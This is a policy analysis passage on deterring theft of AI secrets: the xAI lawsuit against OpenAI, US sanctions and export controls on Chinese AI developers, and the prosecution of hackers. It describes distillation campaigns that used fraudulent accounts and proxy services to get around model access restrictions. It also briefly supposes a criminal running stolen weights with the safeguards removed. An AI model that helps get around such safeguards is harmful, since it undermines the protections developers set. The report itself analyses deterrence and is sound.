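According to xAI, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI accused one engineer, Xuechen Li, of uploading its source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code to his own device. The same OpenAI recruiter had contacted both through an encrypted messaging app. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, arguing that OpenAI had used the departures to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI replied that Li never worked there and that, before joining OpenAI, Fraiture had deleted anything he took.

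Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI on February 24, 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted by North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026). Even if the engineers had done everything xAI accused them of, xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to steal or used what they took. Lin gave xAI three weeks to try again. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused because it should have done that before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

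xAI's new complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in some of the training techniques he knew and wanted the secrets of xAI's Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed the case again on June 15, this time without permission to refile. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that treating this as pressure to leak secrets could make any employer liable, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). It is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

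Lin's rulings don't establish whether any secrets reached OpenAI, because the case never got to discovery. The best evidence that a company used a secret is in its own records, but the secret's owner can't demand those records until it has alleged enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. Waymo was in a stronger position because it could point to thousands of downloaded files and to a rival that had bought the start-up of the man who took them.

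California law makes it harder to hold a rival liable for secrets a new hire took. In some other states, an owner can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. Beck Reed Riden explains that California rejects this argument and doesn't treat mere possession of a secret as misappropriation. xAI's early success against Li also weakened its case against OpenAI. A court barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Because Li never started, xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had used the files through his work there.

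Owners can sometimes infer theft from a rival's product. The former chief executive of WeRide, a self-driving car company, allegedly founded a competitor with WeRide's source code. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another employee had left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed this independently so fast, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. In another case, a design program had the same unusual bugs as the software its maker had allegedly copied.

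A stolen training technique is much harder to spot in a language model. Developers often release more capable models, and a sudden improvement may come from a company's own research or a published paper. Tishler argues that tracing a stolen file's influence may be impossible without access to the developer's internal systems. Stolen weights would probably be easier to recognise if the thief offered the model to the public, because the copy would behave much like the original. But further training could disguise the copy, and outsiders would have no outputs to compare if the thief used it only internally.

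A rival that distills a model sends its requests through the owner's servers, so the owner may have a good record of what the rival took. But it isn't clear that the rival steals a trade secret by training on answers the owner sold it. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* calls this an open question when the user has agreed to terms that forbid such training. The closest precedent involves a bot that collected more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. An appeals court held that copying on this scale could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. The owner could also sue for breach of contract, without having to prove that the answers contained a secret.

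### Who pays when a company hires a thief?

A company can benefit from its rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, while the staff carry most of the legal risk. Much of what a new employee knows is general skill and experience, which the company is free to use. If the employee also brings files, the company can say it never asked for them. Li lost his job offer and is still defending a lawsuit, while OpenAI has won twice.

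Companies can also refuse to cover awards against the people they hired. In April 2018, before Google's arbitration against Levandowski reached a hearing, Uber told him it would not have to cover a final award, arguing that he had repeatedly assured the company he was not bringing any confidential information from Google. Employees can also face criminal charges, as seven did in the Hytera case. One has pleaded guilty and is awaiting sentencing, and the other six are fugitives.

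But Uber and Hytera both paid heavily, so a company can't rely on the penalties falling only on its employees. The law also covers a company that had reason to know it was getting stolen secrets, which limits how much deliberate ignorance can protect it. Still, a company is in a much better legal position if its managers never discussed the files and nobody copied them onto its systems. It therefore has good reason to tell recruits to bring nothing from their old employers, but less reason to check whether they complied.

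### Does reputation deter companies?

There is little evidence that a scandal over stolen secrets drives away a well-known company's investors, customers and staff, though one might expect the fear of such losses to deter it from stealing. Most of the evidence comes from a few famous cases, where it is hard to separate the effect of the theft from everything else happening to the company.

Those cases suggest that the damage is often modest. A commentator for Fortune (2018) thought the trial had shown Uber to be "at minimum" deceitful. Yet in 2019 SoftBank, Toyota and the car parts maker Denso paid $1 billion for about 14 percent of the self-driving unit that the lawsuit was about. The Next Web's *Uber didn't sell its self-driving dream* (2020) gives the unit's value in April 2019 as $7.25 billion. Hytera said after its sentencing that its business was recovering and that it was expanding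 sales in Europe, Asia and Latin America, though it had an interest in saying so. Huawei lost access to US phone networks because of security concerns, years before its conviction, and it still does a lot of business elsewhere.

Customers may not care much about the theft because they are not its victims. Someone who buys a cheaper radio built with Motorola's code has probably gained from it. AI developers could be more vulnerable, since their business customers send them confidential documents and code and may not trust a company that has taken someone else's. Researchers in high demand can also work elsewhere. We can't judge from the Uber and Hytera cases how strong these effects would be for an AI company.

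OpenAI gave up a senior recruit when it withdrew Li's offer after a competitor accused him of theft. It may have wanted to protect its reputation, but a court had already barred him from starting the job, and employing him would have made OpenAI easier to sue.

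## What changes when the rival firm is outside those courts?

Motorola could collect from Hytera partly because Hytera had subsidiaries in the United States. A Chinese AI developer with no American staff, bank accounts or paying customers has much less to fear from a lawsuit. A US court could still rule against it, probably by default if it didn't defend the case, but the winner would have to find assets to seize. No treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments, and they have rarely done so. Discovery would also be hard, because Chinese law requires companies to get official approval before giving a foreign court data stored in China. Prosecutors could charge people at the developer, but Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* concedes that such indictments would be hard to enforce.

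The US government can still hurt such a firm through the companies it does business with. American chipmakers, cloud providers, banks and investors have to obey US law, and the government can forbid them to deal with the firm. It doesn't need a trial or an arrest to do this. The damage depends on how much the firm needs those American companies.

### What the US government can cut off

AI developers need computing power above all. According to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites, the United States controlled about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in 2025, and China 14 percent.

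The US usually cuts off a firm's supply of American chips by putting it on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on the list. It needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the firm has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Under one recent set of entries, described in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), sellers need a licence for every item that US export rules cover, and officials start from the presumption that they will refuse it.

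A listing does not freeze a firm's money, stop Americans from investing in it or reliably keep it from using American chips. Chinese developers have rented computing power through intermediaries, trained models in Southeast Asian data centres and physically carried their training data abroad. Some companies have set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. A US rule extends the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but the government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

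Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.AI, has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software exploits at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The comparison appears in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a joint report by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee. Zhipu might have advanced faster without the listing, but after 20 months on the list it was still not far from the frontier.

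Financial sanctions can do more damage. Banks settle many international dollar payments through the United States, so a firm that loses access to American banks may struggle to pay a supplier in a third country. It also loses American investors, and foreign investors may stay away for fear of being sanctioned themselves.

Export markets are harder to close to a developer that publishes its weights. The government can stop an American company from paying a Chinese developer, but it can't recall a model that the company has already downloaded, adapted and renamed. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had all used Chinese open-weight models. Developers would lose more from sanctions if they earned more from such customers, and some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate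 separate agreements.

### How PAIPA works

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, or PAIPA, became law in January 2023. It covers foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, and those who give it significant support. The theft must have happened on or after January 5, 2023, and must threaten US security, foreign policy or the economy. If the offender is a company, the president must impose at least five of 12 possible penalties, ranging from a ban on large bank loans to a complete freeze on its assets.

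Under PAIPA, it is enough that a private company benefited from the theft. Officials do not have to link the theft to a foreign government, the requirement that led prosecutors to lose their economic espionage convictions against Linwei Ding.

In practice, officials have a lot of discretion over whether to impose the sanctions. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes them as mandatory, but the duty to punish begins only when officials identify someone as a thief or a supporter. They identified no one for more than three years. The first action came in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen hacking tools and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

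### The sanctions on Zhisuan and its investor

On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up Ding founded while working at Google, under PAIPA. It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, the Beijing incubator that had taken a stake in Zhisuan, along with two of MiraclePlus's funds and a related partnership.

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, set out the penalties in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). It froze any property of the funds and the partnership under US jurisdiction and banned transactions with them, except for importing goods. It also barred US banks from lending any of them more than $10 million in a year, blocked their foreign-exchange deals and bank transfers under US jurisdiction, and banned Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. These are five sanctions from the menu, but the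 asset freeze already covers much of what the other four prohibit.

Anyone doing business with MiraclePlus and its three related entities has a three-month period, ending January 19, 2027, to wind it down. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) notes that this period does not apply to Zhisuan, so Americans had to stop dealing with the start-up at once.

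Zhisuan probably had little left to lose, because its founder had been convicted and it had no competitive product. MiraclePlus had much more to lose, because it runs a programme for Chinese start-ups and manages funds that back them. The sanctions affect its whole business, although its stake in Zhisuan was small. It is unclear how badly they hurt it. OFAC gives both funds the alternative name "RMB fund", which suggests that they raise and invest Chinese currency and may have little need for dollars.

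The State Department treated MiraclePlus's investment as significant support for the theft, although it did not accuse the firm of taking Google's files and no criminal court had tried it. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that Ding applied to the programme claiming experience with Google's internal technology and promoted his company's ability to replicate Google's infrastructure in China. An investor could take those claims as a warning or as an ordinary boast about a founder's career. After these sanctions, an incubator that wants American partners has good reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

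Sanctions have an advantage over prosecution here, because jailing Ding does nothing to an investor in Beijing who might back the next engineer like him. But MiraclePlus had none of a criminal defendant's protections, such as the right to make the government prove its case before the punishment starts.

China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures" without specifying any, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry said China's progress in AI came from long-term research and investment, not from stealing trade secrets.

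### Does naming a distiller lead to punishment?

Distillation is a good test of whether identifying a foreign firm leads to a penalty, because victims can often detect it as it happens. As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

The accusations became much more specific in February 2026. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. The developers reached Claude through commercial proxy services,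 one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Google reported similar attempts on Gemini.

The White House responded on April 23 with a memorandum from its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios. He wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and promised to share information with US companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. None of this penalised the three firms, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* acknowledges.

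In June the US government came close to punishing DeepSeek on separate grounds, for its alleged support of China's military and intelligence services (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*). An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

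US security agencies accused six firms in their September advisory, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). On November 20 the two House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on capabilities extracted from American models. One of their main recommendations was to penalize those who do this, three of whom the companies had named nine months earlier.

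### What the government had imposed by December 2026

Chinese AI companies did face several new measures in 2026, but for other reasons:

| Measure | Who it affects | Stated reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Zhipu | Helping to modernise the military | In force since January 2025 |
| Entity List | DeepSeek, among 100-plus firms | Support for military and intelligence services | Approved, but withheld as of June 2026 |
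| Public accusation | Six China-based firms | Distillation | Made in September 2026 |
| PAIPA sanctions | Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities | Theft of Google's trade secrets | In force since October 2026 |
| Licence rule for data centres | All firms headquartered in China | Access to advanced chips | In force since November 2026 |
| Entity List | An Alibaba subsidiary and six Megaspeed companies | Risk of diverting chips | Added in November 2026 |

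Of these measures, only the public accusation responds to distillation, and it carries no legal penalty. The government does not appear to have sanctioned any firm for distilling a model. Officials put Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary on the Entity List about 11 weeks after naming Alibaba in the advisory, but ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes that listing to concern that the listed companies might pass restricted chips to unauthorised users.

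In the deterrence model, *p* is high for these firms but reach is low. The law already allows the government to list them, but reach has stayed low so far because the government is reluctant to accept the diplomatic consequences.

The data centre rule may well harm Chinese developers more than anything else in the table. Data centres outside China now need a licence to provide firms headquartered in China with "significant" computing power from advanced American chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

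But the rule is a poor deterrent against distillation because it applies to every Chinese firm, including those that have never distilled anything. Moonshot can't regain its access by stopping, and it may even have a stronger motive to distil, since copying a capability takes less computing power than developing it.

The American developers' own defences seem to be having some effect. Zhipu had planned to release a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but it was delayed. A source told The Business Times that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become increasingly effective. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure from American rivals and the government. This is some evidence against Just Security's view, from earlier in the year, that technical defences won't deter Chinese developers. The defences can make distillation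 less rewarding, even if they don't remove the motive for it. However, the evidence is thin, because it comes from anonymous sources and Zhipu released a smaller model in November that it says matches much larger ones.

### Is distillation theft at all?

The case for calling distillation theft is strongest when the distiller lied. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false identities to get around a ban on Chinese users has done more than break a website's terms. Just Security suggests that a law against unauthorised computer access might fit this conduct better than trade secret law. PAIPA worked against Zhisuan, but it is an uncertain basis for sanctions against DeepSeek because it is unclear whether a model's answers can be trade secrets.

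The case against distillation itself is weaker. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as standard practice in talks in July. American developers also face accusations of hypocrisy, because they trained their models on huge amounts of material from the internet, often without asking its owners. This makes it harder to persuade other countries that training on someone else's output is theft, though it does not excuse the fake accounts.

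There is also a dispute about how much the Chinese firms gained. Just Security accepts that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular developer's work, and most of the published evidence comes from the companies that complained. Outsiders can't tell how much the sixteen million exchanges improved the resulting models. A moderate penalty might deter a developer that saves a few months through distillation, but even a severe one might not deter a developer that can't compete without it.

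### The case for phased sanctions

Just Security proposes tightening restrictions in stages. Commerce would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. This would end their chance of buying chips such as Nvidia's H200, for which the government relaxed its export policy in January 2026. Next, the president would declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows wide restrictions on foreign transactions. Officials could then bar US cloud companies from training the listed firms' models, and freeze the assets of individual engineers and proxy operators. The government would freeze the firms' own assets only if the firms carried on.

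Going slowly makes sense because a threat loses its force once the government has carried it out. At each stage, a firm would still have something to lose and would know how to avoid losing it, for example by dismantling its network of fake accounts.

China can retaliate, however, most painfully by restricting exports of critical minerals, because the United States has hardly any capacity to separate heavy rare earths. The June decision shows how much fear of retaliation influences officials. If they withheld a listing that their own panel had approved on military grounds, DeepSeek can reasonably doubt that they would impose a harsher penalty for distillation.

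### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has considered making the threat more credible. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on April 15, would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks", and the department would publish their names. The president could freeze the assets of any entity identified. A committee would also have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, but only those identified after the first assessment, so the bill as introduced would give firms that had already distilled American models a chance to stop.

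The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the model theft bill on April 22. It was one of several export-control bills that Congress might attach to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on US defence policy. The House passed its version of that act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October the latest Senate version was still the one passed in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On November 17, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the act without restrictions that might harm the chip industry. It is unclear whether either version includes the model theft bill, which could not take effect through the defence act until that act became law.

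One objection is that the bill defines an attack too broadly. The definition includes using fake credentials and evading access controls, but also merely breaking terms of service that forbid training another model on the outputs. Each developer writes its own terms, so a private company would largely decide which conduct could expose a foreigner to sanctions. The bill also covers attackers outside China and Russia, so a literal reading could include a French university that trained a small research model on answers from a chatbot it paid to use.

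Supporters could reply that the bill excludes training the owner has permitted, and that sanctions on the university aren't mandatory, since the Entity List committee could vote no and the asset freeze is optional. These limits offer some reassurance, but researchers would still have to rely on officials' restraint, and the State Department would have to publish the names of those it identified even if no sanctions followed.

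Just Security reports that industry groups have also objected to the burden on American cloud companies. A cloud company would have to check whether a customer was a listed developer, an affiliate or a front, and proxy services already specialise in hiding that. An asset freeze would affect more businesses, because it could disrupt payments, hosting and licences. It would also raise awkward legal questions for American companies that have built products on the Chinese firms' open-weight models.

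## What do criminals risk when their home country will not extradite them?

A hacker who works from home in Russia usually risks an American prison only if he leaves the country, because the Russian government won't extradite him. If he committed the same crime from London or Florida, he could expect the police to arrest him at home. Sanctions may not hurt him either. They hurt a company that needs American banks, investors or chips, but a hacker who gets paid in cryptocurrency may need none of these.

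### How extradition works and why it fails

Extradition is the formal handover of a suspect from one country to another, usually under a treaty that says which crimes qualify. The country that wants the suspect sends a request, and courts in the other country check that it meets the treaty's conditions. Typically the alleged conduct must be a crime in both countries. A minister often makes the final decision. Suspects can fight the request at each stage, so extradition can take a long time. Police in Cyprus arrested Searzhudin Aktulayev, a Russian accused of spreading malicious software, in May 2025, but he didn't reach the United States for another 15 months, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026).

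A country usually has no duty to extradite anyone without a treaty, and the United States has none with Russia. Some constitutions also forbid extraditing citizens. Article 61 of Russia's constitution does, and Lypko (2026) notes in *Arrest and Sentencing Disparities Across Russian-Speaking Threat Actors* that Ukraine and Moldova have the same ban. Even where the law allows extradition, a government can refuse for political reasons.

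A country that bans extraditing its own citizens can still try them at home for crimes against foreigners. In July 2025 Ukraine's security service and French police jointly arrested the longtime administrator of XSS, a forum where Russian-speaking criminals do business. The ban also doesn't cover foreigners. Muncaster (2026), in *Hacker Extradited from Ukraine Pleads Guilty to Ryuk Ransomware Charge*, reported that an Armenian whom Ukraine had extradited to the United States pleaded guilty over his role in the Ryuk ransomware operation. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

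Russia has also put some wanted men on trial, with very different results. The FBI offered $10 million for help catching Mikhail Matveev, who had worked with several ransomware groups. In December 2024 a court in Kaliningrad convicted him and sentenced him to 18 months of "restriction of freedom", which limits a person's movements without sending them to prison.

### What Russia expects in return

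Russian courts do convict hackers. Lypko counted 2,490 convictions under Russia's computer crime laws between 2014 and 2025. The median sentence in his cases was 6.8 years in Russia and about four in the United States. But roughly 70 percent of the publicly known arrests in Russia involved Russian victims.

A hacker who wants the Russian police to leave him alone avoids targets in Russia and its neighbours. Some malicious programs check the keyboard layout to avoid infecting computers in former Soviet countries. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study by Recorded Future, a company that tracks hackers, found that ransomware groups now also rule out attacks on countries friendly to Russia, such as China, India and Brazil.

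Avoiding Russian victims doesn't always protect cybercriminals in Russia. Recorded Future argues that since 2023 the Russian state has gone from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them. It thinks many pay the security services for protection, and that the services also ask for stolen data or attacks in return. The state can more easily give up criminals who provide only money.

Russia jailed Sergei Ivanov, the owner of the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex, in 2024. That September, American and European authorities seized servers and funds from Cryptex and two related services, which the US government accuses of laundering over $1 billion. About a week later, Russian investigators announced their own case. They claimed nearly 100 arrests and $16 million in seized cash, and Ivanov was still in jail awaiting trial that December. Recorded Future doubts that anyone could have prepared so many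 arrests in a week. It infers that the Russian authorities had been watching Cryptex for some time and acted when foreign pressure made it in their interest.

The leaders of Conti, a ransomware group, have fared better. German police have named Vitalii Kovalev as its head, but Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against him by autumn 2025. Leaked chats suggest that the group's ties to Russian intelligence may explain this. One senior member mentioned contacts in Russia's foreign intelligence service who wanted information about COVID-19, and the group supposedly also targeted members of the investigative network Bellingcat for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

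Criminals may exaggerate their connections in private chats, and Recorded Future treats such evidence as an indication rather than proof. But its account fits the record of who has gone to prison. In January 2022, weeks before invading Ukraine, Russia arrested members of REvil, another ransomware group whose attacks had angered Washington. Lypko found that 18 of the 27 cases in which Russia seemed to cooperate with the West date from early 2022, and he thinks Russia was using them as diplomatic leverage. In June 2025 a Russian court convicted four REvil members of trafficking in payment card data and sentenced them to time served.

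A hacker who bribes an official for protection can't sue if the protection fails. DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024) describes a Russian security officer who went to prison for taking hackers' bribes. His lawyers argued that he was guilty of fraud instead, since he had never delivered the protection he sold.

### What a sheltered hacker still risks

The most serious remaining risk is arrest while traveling abroad. Lypko found that 79 percent of the arrests of suspects from former Soviet countries took place outside the suspect's own country. Of the 266 Russians whom Western governments had charged or sanctioned, 83 were eventually caught, only 11 of them in Russia. Russia mostly held those 11 over unrelated domestic matters.

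Other countries can extradite suspects years after the alleged crime. Aktulayev is one of three Russians whom Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand handed over between June and September 2026, and the charges against him concern files sent to about 80,000 people in 2016 and 2017. In November, Italy extradited a Kazakh, Roman Khlynovskiy, over ransomware attacks on American schools and hospitals. He faces up to 27 years in prison (Greig, 2026, *Kazakh ransomware hacking suspect extradited from Italy*). Prosecutors still have to prove their case against each of these men.

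Western governments also use sanctions, which rose from 14 percent of the Western actions in Lypko's data before 2022 to 43 percent afterwards. They fall mainly on businesses that serve criminals, such as hosting companies that ignore complaints about their customers. A hacker who keeps his savings in Russia has little that a foreign government can freeze, and the service companies can adapt. After the United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian hosting company, in July 2025, Aeza moved some of its infrastructure to companies in Serbia and Britain and still took payment through Russian systems.

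Police can seize servers abroad without catching anyone. Since May 2024, a campaign led by Europol, the EU's police agency, has combined such seizures with publicly naming suspects. Police put suspects on the EU's most-wanted list and released videos meant to unsettle them and encourage others to inform on them. Naming suspects makes travel riskier for them and probably helps corrupt officials at home work out whom to extort. In a criminal forum's debate about whether it was safer to work from Russia and pay off the authorities, one user warned that eventually "money will run out and your own will eat you to the bone".

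Criminals are also at risk from their partners, because they can't enforce their deals in court. In July 2025 a hacker complained on a forum that the ransomware group Qilin had cheated him out of $48,000, but the forum's administrators closed the dispute without penalising Qilin. A few months earlier, a member of another group, RansomHub, had posted what he said was the real name of a traitor in the group. An arrest can also expose everyone the suspect worked with. After a member of REvil was arrested in November 2023, the group Black Basta wiped the cryptocurrency wallets and data it had shared with him.

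### Caught abroad, and sometimes sent home

Yevgeniy Nikulin's case may be the closest to what a thief of AI secrets would face, because he was a Russian who broke into American technology companies. Czech police arrested him in Prague in October 2016. The Czech government extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 88 months in prison. He got out in February 2023, after more than six years in custody.

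Roman Seleznev, the son of a member of the Russian parliament, stole credit card data, costing businesses and banks an estimated $169 million. He had been under indictment in the United States for three years when he went on holiday to the Maldives in July 2014. The Maldives had no extradition treaty with the United States, but it handed him to American agents. He was sentenced to 27 years, the longest American sentence Lypko found in such cases.

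Seleznev served only ten of those years. On August 1, 2024, the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange that also freed Evan Gershkovich, an American reporter held in Russia. Vladislav Klyushin went home in the same exchange after less than three and a half years in custody. He had received a nine-year sentence for his part in a scheme that made $93 million by trading on confidential information stolen from companies.

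Recorded Future suggests that Russia wanted Seleznev back because of his father, and wanted Klyushin back because his company worked for the Kremlin and one of his co-defendants was a military intelligence officer. Nikulin got no such deal. A well-connected hacker can therefore hope that even a long sentence will end early, but an ordinary hacker would be unwise to count on it.

### Scattered Spider and the hackers who live within reach

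Scattered Spider is a loose group of mostly young, English-speaking hackers known for tricking company employees into giving up their passwords. Several members lived in Britain or the United States.

In August 2025, a judge sentenced Noah Urban, a 20-year-old from Florida, to ten years for stealing cryptocurrency and company documents. The Record's *Scattered Spider affiliate given 10 year sentence* reports that prosecutors had asked for eight years and that he also had to repay $13 million. Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old Briton, pleaded guilty in April 2026 over text messages that helped Scattered Spider break into at least a dozen major technology companies, Krebs on Security reported. Prosecutors said he and others used stolen passwords to take at least $8 million in cryptocurrency.

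Two members of Scattered Spider attacked Transport for London, the city's transport authority, at the start of September 2024. British police arrested one of them, Owen Flowers, three days after the attack ended and found him in the middle of hacking two American healthcare companies, according to Britain's National Crime Agency. His laptop contained videos he had made of the other attacker, Thalha Jubair, inside the transport authority's systems. The attack cost the authority £29 million. Both men pleaded guilty on the day their trial was due to start, and in July 2026 each got five and a half years. They were 18 and 20. Despite the arrests, hackers were still claiming attacks as Scattered Spider in early 2026, SecurityWeek reported.

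Urban's sentence is about ten times as long as Linwei Ding's, probably in part because Urban's victims could say how much money they had lost. A hacker who demanded a ransom for stolen weights would also struggle to argue that he intended no loss.

"Criminal" is therefore too broad a category for estimating what a thief has to fear. Matveev had a $10 million reward on his head and stayed out of prison, while Flowers was a teenager and got more than five years. Lypko's figures show how much nationality matters among people whom Western governments have publicly charged or sanctioned:

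| Nationality | People named | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 266 | 83 | 31% |
| Moldovan | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Ukrainian | 49 | 34 | 69% |
| Latvian | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Kazakh | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Estonian | 15 | 15 | 100% |

Most of these groups are small, so only the gap between Russians and Ukrainians rests on many cases. The Russian total also includes hackers who worked for the state, whom few officials would expect to arrest. On the other hand, prosecutors often keep charges secret until they have the suspect in custody. Suspects who are still free and whose charges are secret don't appear in the data, which makes the share caught look higher than it is.

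### How often does hacking lead to an arrest?

Lypko's percentages describe people whom investigators had already identified, so they are a rough guide to *r*, the reach of a prison sentence. Most hackers are never identified, so the ratio of arrests to all reported crimes is much lower.

*To Catch a Hacker*, a report by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues at the think tank Third Way, gives the best-known American estimate of how often computer crime leads to an arrest. They found fewer than 1,000 arrests for computer crime in the United States in 2016, compared with 298,728 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre, a rate of about 0.3 percent. Assuming that only one victim in six reports the crime, they put the true rate nearer 0.05 percent.

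More recent British figures are just as low. In the year to March 2025, police in England and Wales recorded 55,576 offences under the Computer Misuse Act, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. The national fraud bureau passed 2,202 offences to local forces to investigate, and 61 cases ended in a charge or court summons, about one for every 900 offences recorded. For all crimes with a victim, such as theft and assault, the rate was 6.3 percent.

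None of these numbers is the chance that a particular hacker gets caught:

- The American estimate divides arrests mostly for hacking by complaints about every kind of internet crime, including ordinary fraud. Its authors thought at most 193,700 of the complaints described serious attempts to break into something. Using that figure instead would raise the rate to about 0.5 percent.
- The British charges may relate to offences from earlier years, and London's police had trouble submitting their data. A government answer on Parallel Parliament counts 992 offences under the same act that reached a first court hearing in the five years to March 2025, or about 200 a year. But one defendant can account for several of them.
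- Official statistics miss a lot of cybercrime. The National Academies describe American data as fragmented, with many crimes going unreported.

A low rate per crime can also hide a substantial risk per criminal. If every crime carried an independent 0.3 percent chance of arrest, someone who committed 100 of them would face a risk of

> 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

of at least one arrest.

Police also concentrate on the biggest cases. The Transport for London investigation took almost two years, and a break-in at a frontier AI company would probably get at least as much attention. The thief's chance of being identified would then be far higher than one in 300. Even so, a hacker who never leaves Russia might only be put on a wanted list.

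### What a criminal could do with stolen AI

Any account of what a criminal would do with a frontier model's weights is partly guesswork. Criminals already sell access to other people's AI accounts, as the thefts linked to the Fireworks AI breach showed. Weights would be harder to sell, because the obvious buyers are rival developers and governments, and a developer that courts can reach would take a big risk by buying them. A buyer in Russia might be easier to find, since brokers such as Operation Zero already deal in hacking tools there.

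Extortion would suit many existing groups better. Recorded Future describes several ransomware groups that no longer lock files and only threaten to publish what they stole. Model weights would be well suited to this kind of threat because nobody can recall them once they are public. The average ransom payment in early 2025 was about $550,000, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs to develop, so a thief might well ask for much more. But the company could never be sure that the thief had deleted every copy, which is a good reason not to pay.

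A criminal could also run the model himself, with its safeguards removed, to write scams or find weaknesses in software. He would need a lot of computing power, which he could also steal. Running the model seems a weaker motive for such a difficult theft, because anyone can download an open-weight model for free.

### Would stealing a frontier model cost a hacker his protection?

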